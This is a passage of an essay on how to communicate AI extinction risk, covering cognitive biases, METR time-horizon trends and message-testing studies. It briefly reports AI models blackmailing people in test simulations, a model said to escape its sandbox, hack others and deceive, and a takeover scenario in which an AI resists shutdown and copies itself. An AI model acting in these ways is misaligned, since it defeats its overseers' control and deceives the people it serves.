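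Tversky and Kahneman found the fallacy even among professional forecasters. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked some attendees how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason to expect a suspension, which made the longer story easier to believe.

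A story about AI could have five steps:

1. A company builds an AI that can do AI research.
2. That AI helps create a far more capable successor.
3. The successor has goals its makers didn't intend.
4. The makers fail to notice.
5. The successor becomes powerful enough to prevent them from switching it off.

Suppose each step has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step likely may think the ending is likely too, although on these numbers it probably won't happen. A sixth step at 80%, such as the AI releasing an engineered virus, would lower the probability to 26% but might make the story more convincing.

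*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a well-known scenario of this kind. It describes how a fictional company automates AI research, and has two endings, in one of which AI wipes out humanity. Unlike a bare probability, a scenario lets readers see how one event might lead to another and say where they disagree. But the chance that events will follow this exact course is tiny, and readers could mistake the story for a prediction or wrongly dismiss the whole danger because one event seems implausible.

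Dismissing the danger because one path to it is unlikely would confuse that path's probability with the total risk. If a catastrophe could happen in three mutually exclusive ways, each with a 10% chance, the total risk is 30%. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 27%. So a scenario with a 1% chance of coming true can still illustrate a large risk, but showing that the risk is large requires a separate argument for each of the other paths.

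Critics can also misuse multiplication. Almost any event will look improbable if someone splits it into enough steps and forgets that the earlier steps may make the later ones more likely.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *AI 2027* gained media attention but seemed unrealistic to the public. They have not tested this, and the conjunction fallacy gives some reason to expect the opposite, since a detailed story can seem more likely than a bare claim. Researchers could test it by showing some people the full scenario and others only its ending, then asking both groups how likely the ending is.

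### When more victims make little difference

Scope neglect is concern that barely grows when the number of victims grows many times over. The standard example is a survey from the early 1990s in which the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

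Kahneman and others suggested that people were responding to a mental image of one exhausted bird soaked in oil, which is the same however many birds there are. Another explanation is that people thought of the birds as a share of the population. The survey described even 200,000 birds as about 2%, so all three numbers may have seemed small. Many similar surveys find that people will pay more to save more, but usually not in proportion.

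Anyone who thinks each bird matters should offer noticeably more money for a hundred times as many birds, though not necessarily a hundred times as much, since household budgets are limited.

The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term "psychic numbing" for a similar failure to respond emotionally to human deaths. In a 1997 experiment by Slovic and his colleagues, people thought a water project that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp was more worthwhile if the camp held 11,000 refugees than if it held 250,000. Slovic argues that the feelings that make people care about one death don't grow in proportion to the number of deaths.

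If this carries over to AI, changing "millions could die" to "eight billion could die" may hardly affect how an audience feels. Because extinction would kill everyone, listeners have no larger population to compare the number with and may not notice how extreme it is.

### Why extinction does not seem uniquely bad

Extinction would kill more people than any other disaster, and it would also leave nobody to recover. To test how much this matters to people, Schubert and colleagues adapted a comparison proposed by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes, and a large majority put them in this order from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers then asked that majority which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or the one between 80% and 100% dying. People who choose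 the second think extinction is uniquely bad.

Most people did not. The researchers also gave other groups different versions of the question, with these results:

| Version of the question | British adults who found extinction uniquely bad | American adults who did |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
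| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survival would lead to a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the future that extinction would prevent. More people found extinction uniquely bad in the versions with zebras and sterility, which were meant to make immediate suffering less prominent, though the American result for sterility could be chance. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Among 28 people who worked on or cared most about preventing extinction, 86% found it uniquely bad with no prompting.

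This doesn't show that the unprompted majority made a mistake. In a world of eight billion people, the first 80% is 6.4 billion deaths and the remaining 20% is 1.6 billion. Someone who cares only about people who are alive now is right to find the 6.4 billion worse. Philosophers disagree about whether it matters that future people never come to exist, and the answer to Parfit's question depends partly on that. Besides reminding people about the future, the prompt made clear what the researchers were interested in, because it stated that humanity would have no future if it went extinct. The last version added the assumption that the future would be wonderful, which nobody knows to be true.

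People may also grasp the scale of extinction without making its prevention their top priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when 251 others ranked it among eight issues, they placed it, on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical American in the first survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and said it would have to be 30% to deserve top priority. In a Chinese survey, the figures were 15% and 40%.

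To test whether people were neglecting scope, the researchers asked half of 1,000 Americans how high the risk of everyone in a city of one million dying would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. These participants then answered the same question about all of humanity. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so if expected deaths are all that matter, someone who answered 40% for the city should answer 0.005% for the world.

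The comparison lowered the typical threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants then weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other current issues, the two groups gave nearly the same answers, 0.64 and 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3.

In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The lesson had no detectable effect on the threshold or on priorities, but it lowered the typical estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

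These studies covered extinction from any cause, and the later ones gave AI as one example. They suggest that voters give AI low priority for reasons besides misunderstanding the stakes. People may care more about suffering they can see now, or doubt that more spending would help. Participants did think governments could meaningfully reduce the risk, rating their ability at 5.8 out of 7, but they rated ordinary citizens' ability at only 3.0.

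### Growth that outruns intuition

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate where exponential growth leads by treating it as linear, as if it added the same amount in each period instead of multiplying by the same factor. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a research review, notes that psychologists have studied the bias since the 1970s and found it even in people with advanced training in mathematics.

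In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the number of COVID cases on each of the previous five days. People guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, as if cases had grown linearly. On average, they underestimated the growth by 46%.

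Two further experiments reduced the bias. In one, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget the spread speeds up. Their guesses were closer to the true curve than those of participants who had not read it, and they supported social distancing more. In the other, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Some had to work it out in five three-day steps. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who answered all at once, and they also supported distancing more.

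The steps helped because people who assume a constant increase greatly underestimate repeated doubling. If cases double every three days, five doublings multiply them by 32. Someone who instead adds the first three days' increase four more times expects only 6 times the starting number.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the research with German students in November 2020. They found a similarly strong bias, and a simple explanation again reduced it and raised approval of restrictions. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports that people make smaller errors when given a doubling time ("cases double every three days") than when given the equivalent growth rate ("cases grow by 26% a day"). Knowing about the bias isn't enough to avoid it. In that study, more than four-fifths of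 the people who estimated case numbers expected others to guess too low, but they still showed the bias themselves.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the same bias hides the urgency of regulating AI, because AI that helps to improve AI could make progress compound. Figures from the evaluation group METR can illustrate the difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

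A year contains 12 ÷ 3.6, or about 3.3, doublings, which would multiply 27 hours by about 10. Someone thinking in straight lines might instead reason that the last doubling added 13.5 hours in 3.6 months and expect the same increase again in each such period:

| Months from now | If the horizon keeps doubling | If it grows in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 3.6 | 54 hours | 40.5 hours |
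| 7.2 | 108 hours | 54 hours |
| 10.8 | 216 hours | 67.5 hours |
| 12 | about 270 hours | 72 hours |

This calculation is not a forecast, because the doubling time could change in either direction. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for exponential growth and forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Soon afterward, METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, though with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Within weeks of making the forecast, Cotra felt it had been too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

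The starting point is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time hardly depended on how one handles uncertainty about human completion times. The horizons were less reliable, because a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same error applied to the latest figure of 27 hours, the true value could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

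Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR uses self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, mostly in software, and warns that ordinary work is messier, so a horizon of 270 hours would not mean that AI could replace an employee for seven weeks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Counting tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, he finds that extrapolations of METR's measure exceed the task lengths seen inside the companies by a factor of 33 to 41, and that *AI 2027* exceeds them by a factor of more than 110. But the scenario's publishers,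 quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, call METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

Exponential growth bias is a mistake about where a given rate of growth leads, so a listener who doubts that the doubling will continue is not showing it. Epidemics stop doubling too, when the virus runs out of people to infect. The way to detect the bias is to ask people to assume that the doubling continues and then say where the horizon will be in a year. An answer near 72 hours would show the bias. Everyone already understood that more COVID infections were bad, but someone who correctly calculates 270 hours still needs a reason to think that more capable AI is more dangerous.

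### Wording a warning about something new

An advocate can use a real event to make the danger easier to picture, provided they say how it differs from the catastrophe they fear. For example, they could describe the simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The models pursued a goal against people's wishes, but only in a test, and without the power to do much harm. An invented story can also work if the advocate says it is invented. Either kind of story is better evidence that something could happen than that it probably will.

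A longer scenario needs a statement such as "This is one way it could happen, and we don't expect these exact events", so that readers don't treat it as a forecast. The advocate should estimate the total risk separately and briefly describe at least one other path, so that readers who reject one event in the story don't think they have refuted the whole argument. The advocate can cut details that aren't needed to explain how one step leads to the next, even if they make the story more gripping.

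Bigger numbers will probably do little to convey scale. Advocates can convey what is distinctive about extinction by saying that nobody would be left to rebuild, and a comparison with the loss of a single city may help people see how much larger the stakes are. Judging by Coleman and colleagues' results, neither is likely by itself to make AI a higher priority for voters. Advocates who want that would do better to explain what a particular law would achieve and cost. Listeners who care mainly about people alive now can worry about extinction without changing their ethics, since it would kill all of those people.

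Doubling times are clearer than growth rates, and intermediate steps are clearer than a single distant figure. Starting from METR's November figures, an advocate could write: "If this pace continues, 27 hours will become 54 by March, 108 by the end of June and about 270 by next November." The advocate should keep the "if" and explain in the next sentence why they expect the pace to continue.

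## Everyday harms or extinction: which theme moves people

Advocates who fear extinction can open with other harms. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with jobs and children, then using the public pressure to win laws that also guard against catastrophe. A tech founder new to AI safety makes a similar case in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on LessWrong. But Soares thinks people who fear extinction should say so plainly. Whether this approach works is a separate question from whether it is honest to lead with a harm one worries about less.

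The case for emphasizing everyday harms rests partly on psychological distance, which is how far removed something seems from a person's own life. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman distinguish distance in time, in space, between oneself and others, and between the real and the hypothetical. A layoff at one's own company is close in all four ways. Extinction would affect everyone everywhere, so it is distant mainly because it seems unlikely and far in the future.

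Telling people that a threat will arrive sooner may not be enough to alarm them. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment by political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. Three groups each read a different arrival date for job-threatening AI (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth got no date. People told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates, though they may not have believed the date.

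Relevance looks more promising. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) tested 17 ways of motivating people on a sample of 7,624. Those that stressed social relevance were the most effective at getting people to share news articles. But people may share a message without doing more for the cause, as in Vlasceanu's climate study.

Some critics of extinction warnings rely on a different idea, the finite pool of worry. This is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat means worrying less about others. If it is true, talk of extinction could make people care less about AI's present harms. Emphasizing present harms would have a similar drawback, because talk of jobs could make people worry less about extinction.

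### Eighteen messages in sets of four

The best-known evidence for leading with everyday harms is a survey that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on October 20 and 21, 2025. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to mobilize the public on AI. The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

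The survey used MaxDiff. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. The researchers then weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

Jobs came first and children second. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and the other three themes did worse, with existential risk last overall. Existential risk was last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it was the weakest theme "across all demographics" is overstated.

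The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people called it least compelling from the number of times they called it most compelling, then divide by how often it appeared. The 1,063 respondents answered 15,945 questions, which showed messages 63,780 times in total, or about 3,543 times for each of the 18 messages. If people picked one message as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 700 times, its score would be 500 ÷ 3,543, or about 0.14. A message picked equally often each way would score zero.

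Every question produces one "most" and one "least," so the 18 messages' scores must add up to about zero, however persuasive the messages are as a group. The low score for existential risk can't show how many readers an extinction message would win over or put off, because the study had no control group that saw no message. The researchers also didn't observe anyone signing or writing anything.

The large number of appearances also makes the comparison between themes look more precise than it is. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower its average. Mental health did poorly mainly because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero. Three different messages about extinction might also have done better or worse.

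Weapons of mass destruction can also cause a catastrophe, and they outscored inequality, an everyday concern, so the result doesn't mean people dismiss every large-scale danger. The weapons theme did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The researchers suspect that global tensions raised its score.

The jobs theme also has a weakness, because it can move people without suggesting anything to vote for. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their work but rarely saw the threat to it as a political issue, and they often considered retraining their own responsibility.

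### A British trial that counted signatures

A later trial by Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes it as a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. After participants read about various AI harms, the Lab used an index to compare their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

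Extinction came last again, this time in another country and in a study with a stronger design. But its index value of 14 doesn't necessarily mean that the extinction text had a seventh of the effect of the environmental one, because that depends on how the Lab built the index. The petition figure covers all the harms together, so it can't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often. The trial also suggests that jobs may be a weaker theme for action than the Seismic survey implies. Seismic didn't test the environment as a theme, and the Lab's index didn't treat children as a separate one.

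The Lab reported that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which may help explain the ranking. A reader can be angry at a company that drains a town's water, whereas extinction may seem to have no culprit yet. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* mentions the Lab's separate finding that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The theme that makes people most afraid of AI may therefore differ from the one that makes them act.

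The post treats PauseAI's London march as further evidence, comparing its roughly 300 participants with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures. But marching takes far more effort than signing. The march was also a poor test of extinction as a theme because, according to Transformer, speakers and marchers talked about water use, stolen artwork and corporate power as well as human survival. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the funding page for the Lab's project, acknowledges that messages that work in experiments may not mobilize people in real life.

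### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that warnings about extinction make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it on 10,800 people in three experiments, registering their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

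Participants in each experiment saw either five headlines with short introductions or nothing. The headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. To keep the style uniform, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in *The New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

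The third experiment included all three kinds of rating. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd, since human extinction would be far worse. The ten-point scale may have left no room to rate extinction higher, or participants may not have grasped its magnitude, as research on scope neglect would predict.

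The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with seeing no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some differences would look significant by chance. The last column applies their correction for this.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
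| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short (p = 0.051) |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines raised concern about catastrophe, and most of the estimates for immediate harms rose too. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which on its own would be some evidence that the headlines distract people from immediate harms. But the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, found a slight rise. Distraction could still be too small for these experiments to detect, or could take longer than a few minutes to develop.

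Research on other threats also gives the finite pool of worry little support. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change, which participants considered the bigger threat. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review, calls the evidence mixed, citing studies in which climate worry, online discussion and attention to climate news fell during the pandemic. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival hypothesis, affect generalization, in which worry about one threat spreads to others. The rise in perceived capability for immediate harm in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment fits this hypothesis better.

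Attention may be more limited than worry, since a person can be concerned about many problems at once, but a front page has one lead story and a committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to current harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. That is evidence against a severe distraction effect, but attention to AI of every kind has grown enormously, so current harms could have received more attention each year and still less than they would have without the talk of extinction.

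Hoes and Gilardi's hypothesis also covers only whether warnings about extinction distract people from everyday harms. An advocate who plans to start with jobs and children needs to know whether those themes distract people from extinction, which they might do even if the reverse effect is absent.

### Last place with a positive effect

The Seismic survey and the Zurich experiments both found that everyday harms concern people more than extinction does. In the Zurich experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines still raise concern about catastrophe. This is compatible with the survey, because a ranking of concerns can't show how headlines affect them.

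Ranking messages by their effect doesn't show whether a lower-ranked message helps or backfires. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 18% after a message about jobs and 13% after a message about extinction. The extinction message ranks below the jobs message, but it still adds three signatures for every hundred readers. The ranking would be the same if only 8% signed after reading about extinction. An advocate would want to keep the extinction message at 13% but drop it at 8%.

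The researchers also measured different outcomes. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people act, while Hoes and Gilardi reported results on what people believe about AI. A campaign that needs signatures this month has reason to prefer evidence about action, and one that wants the public to understand a danger may do better with evidence about belief. The ranking of themes matters most where space is short, as in a 30-second advertisement that may have room for only one. A book or a speech can cover both.

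### From current harms to catastrophe in one script

Engagious, an American research firm, tested messages that combined the themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its most successful script had four parts:

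1. Current problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy.
2. An emerging problem: an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Engagious describes it, an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and engaged in deception.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI itself becoming a threat.
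4. Government action: federal testing for risks, reports of incidents, a "kill switch," tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws, and more say for citizens over data centers.

The first-round script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the Hugging Face story, which most participants hadn't heard. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering. We would expect this from the availability heuristic, since the story gave people a real example to think of.

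But Engagious changed other things between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. It also added an acknowledgment that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could differences between the people in the two rounds.

Engagious also did not test the order of the script. Before the research, it expected that a speaker would have to start with current concerns to earn credibility, and both rounds followed that order. A script that opened with the escaped model, or with extinction, might have done just as well. The summary doesn't name a sponsor or give group sizes, so readers can't tell who paid for the research or how many people took part. Participants also rated a "techno-optimistic" script, but Engagious describes its arguments as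 weak, so outscoring it would not prove much.

In the first round, participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If that holds more widely, an advocate who only wants those policies may not need to persuade anyone that AI could end humanity. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation," which they associated with bureaucracy.

Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* presents dial tests of five policy messages. The strongest ones named who was responsible, the choice they were making, the stakes and what should be done. A message about jobs or extinction could do all of that, so part of the apparent difference between themes may come from how well the messages were developed.

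### Commissioned polls

Organizations that want a particular result pay for much of the research on AI messages. One such project is a Blue Rose Research slide deck that drew on a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, attacked it in *Polling as Propaganda*.

ITIF objects most persuasively to the choices the poll offered. In one question, respondents had to choose between helping American workers, even if that limited tech companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. Someone who thinks new technology raises wages in the long run has no good answer. ITIF also objects to a question that described the economy as "already rigged for the elite." Sixty-four percent of respondents agreed with that description, but agreement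 with a loaded sentence is weak evidence that people would have put it that way themselves.

ITIF's complaint about selective emphasis is less convincing. ITIF says the deck plays up the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and plays down the split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. But people can consistently be hopeful about AI as it is developing now and think that a machine smarter than everyone would be a disaster. ITIF also dismisses the superintelligence question as science fiction, but that is a reason to disagree with the respondents, not to doubt that they meant their answer.

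The criticism applies only partly to the Seismic survey. Loaded wording inflates agreement, but MaxDiff measures how themes rank against each other. The wording could still distort that ranking if it was more loaded for some themes than for others. The criticism applies more strongly to Engagious, whose participants heard a persuasive script before giving their views on policy. Readers could check whether wording affected either result by testing the same themes in sentences written by someone who hopes for the opposite result.

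### The 2026 midterms

American candidates have since used everyday themes on a large scale. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about AI or about holding tech companies accountable, at an estimated cost of $60 million. Most of these ads tied the industry to the cost of living or corruption. Some promised to protect children, and a few warned of AI's dangers. An Absecon Group analysis, reported in Greenwood's *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (2026), found data center ads from more than 700 candidates. Both parties ran them, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

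Garekar (2026) reported in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* that Paige Cognetti, a Democratic candidate in Pennsylvania, compared data centers to the companies that had once "left us with their mess to clean up." Rising utility bills and fears about jobs had angered voters there. *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for candidates from the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, encourages this approach by connecting AI to job losses, energy bills and parents' worries about their children.

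The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tougher rules on the industry, argues that political campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, so their choices show what works. That is a reasonable inference about which messages win votes, but weaker evidence about how people respond to AI risk arguments, because campaigns look for messages that help them win and may copy one another. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) described a $4 million ad purchase as a test of whether anxiety about AI moves voters in contested House districts. But a campaign can't isolate the effect of its ads unless it chooses at random where to run them. Voters also heard other AI news that fall, including a researcher's public resignation in September.

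Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the side opposing data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, with voters passing 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejecting 13 that would have helped developers. Yet in a postelection poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. The poll could understate AI's influence, because people who were angry about their electricity bills may have chosen the cost of living instead. The results also show how an everyday theme can succeed without making AI itself a priority.

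None of this compares everyday harms with extinction, because hardly any candidate campaigned on extinction. An unusually good experiment on the subject, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), also lacks that comparison, because none of the candidate positions it tested concerned catastrophe. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws. They randomly varied an imaginary candidate's party and position on one AI issue. Both Trump and Harris voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted AI companies to be liable for harming children, though Toscano and Stone caution that people are poor judges of how they will vote.

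### Whether the concern carries over

For someone mainly worried about catastrophe, a campaign about jobs or children succeeds only if it also helps address that worry. Trippenbach and colleagues call this effect spillover, and compare it to how separate concerns about air, wildlife and energy became a single cause, the environment. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise credits climate campaigners with linking traffic pollution to long-term risk. But Trippenbach and colleagues warn that spillover isn't automatic, and that a campaign could get no further than age restrictions on chatbots.

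It may depend mostly on which policies people ask for, since some would help with both kinds of danger and others wouldn't:

| Policy | Against everyday harms | Against a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits on companion chatbots | Protect some children | Almost no help |
| Retraining for laid-off workers | Helps some of them find work | No help |
| Local limits on data centers | Protect a town's water and power | Little help if companies build elsewhere |
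| Liability for harm | Compensates victims and encourages care | Some help, but nobody can sue after extinction |
| Independent tests before release | Can catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm | Can catch dangerous abilities if testers look for them |
| Mandatory incident reports | Reveal patterns of harm | Can reveal warning signs, such as an AI escaping a test |

The local ballot measures belong in the third row because they affect where companies can put buildings but don't require anyone to examine the AI that runs inside them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, similarly thought liability could address some specific harms but not existential risk.

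Lack of public support may not be the main obstacle. Toscano and Stone also asked when AI companies should face major fines or penalties, and found 70% support if a chatbot convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if an AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if an AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. A power failure is far from extinction, but people evidently don't need to hear about children first to want penalties for larger dangers. Voters support such policies but don't prioritize them. Everyday harms could change that, but only if voters come to see AI as one issue rather than as separate issues of electricity, schools and wages.

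Some people may already connect the two. In a *Newsweek* webinar that Mills reported on, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. Trippenbach and colleagues heard similar complaints in their research. Still, losing control of one's working life to a company is a different fear from humanity losing control to a machine, and a voter could want the first problem fixed without believing in the second.

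No experiment has tested spillover directly. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about children, extinction, both in either order, or something unrelated, and then ask whether they support age limits for chatbots and a policy that mainly guards against catastrophe, such as an international limit on training very powerful systems. If the message about children raised support only for age limits, there would be no sign of spillover.

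In the meantime, advocates rely on historical cases. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* uses the case of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died in 2017 after seeing harmful material on Instagram. Her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which gave a regulator broad powers that the government has since extended to AI chatbots. The founder who wrote the post chose the case because it succeeded, and calls the overlap with rules for the most advanced AI the "least proven" part of the argument. Parliament also took until 2023 to pass the act, six years after Russell's death, which is a long time for anyone who expects superintelligence within that period. Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, said at the webinar that he understood the idea of starting with children but thought there was too little time for it. He wanted a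 federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them.

Advocates can campaign on harm to children and still ask for measures that would also help with catastrophic risks. A law requiring companion apps to pass an independent safety test before release would require trained testers and the legal power to block a product, and legislators could later extend both to the most capable AI systems. Raising the minimum age for companion apps would not create that testing capacity or legal power.

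## What happens when people hear the counterarguments

Listeners will eventually hear someone argue that the danger is exaggerated, whichever harm an advocate leads with. The advocate can raise the objections first or wait for critics to do so.

### One-sided and two-sided messages

A one-sided message gives only the case for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also includes arguments against it. A two-sided message is refutational if it answers those arguments and nonrefutational if it only mentions them. "AI could escape human control" is one-sided. Adding "Some people think we could just switch it off" makes it two-sided but leaves the objection unanswered. The advocate could make it refutational by continuing, "But a capable system might copy itself to other computers before anyone noticed a problem."

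Researchers have pooled 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, with 20,111 participants, and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness (a correlation of −0.002). In the 42 comparisons where the two-sided message answered the objections, it was slightly more persuasive (about 0.08). In the 65 where it only mentioned them, it was slightly less persuasive (about −0.05). A correlation of 0.08 means that about 56% of people who read the two-sided message that answered objections would be more persuaded than the median reader of the one-sided message.

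*Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) compared all three kinds using 17 messages. Refutational messages were again the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages and then nonrefutational ones. Results still vary a lot from one message to another. Judging by the pooled studies, a new comparison between a one-sided and a two-sided message could plausibly produce a correlation anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27, so an advocate can't count on getting the average result.

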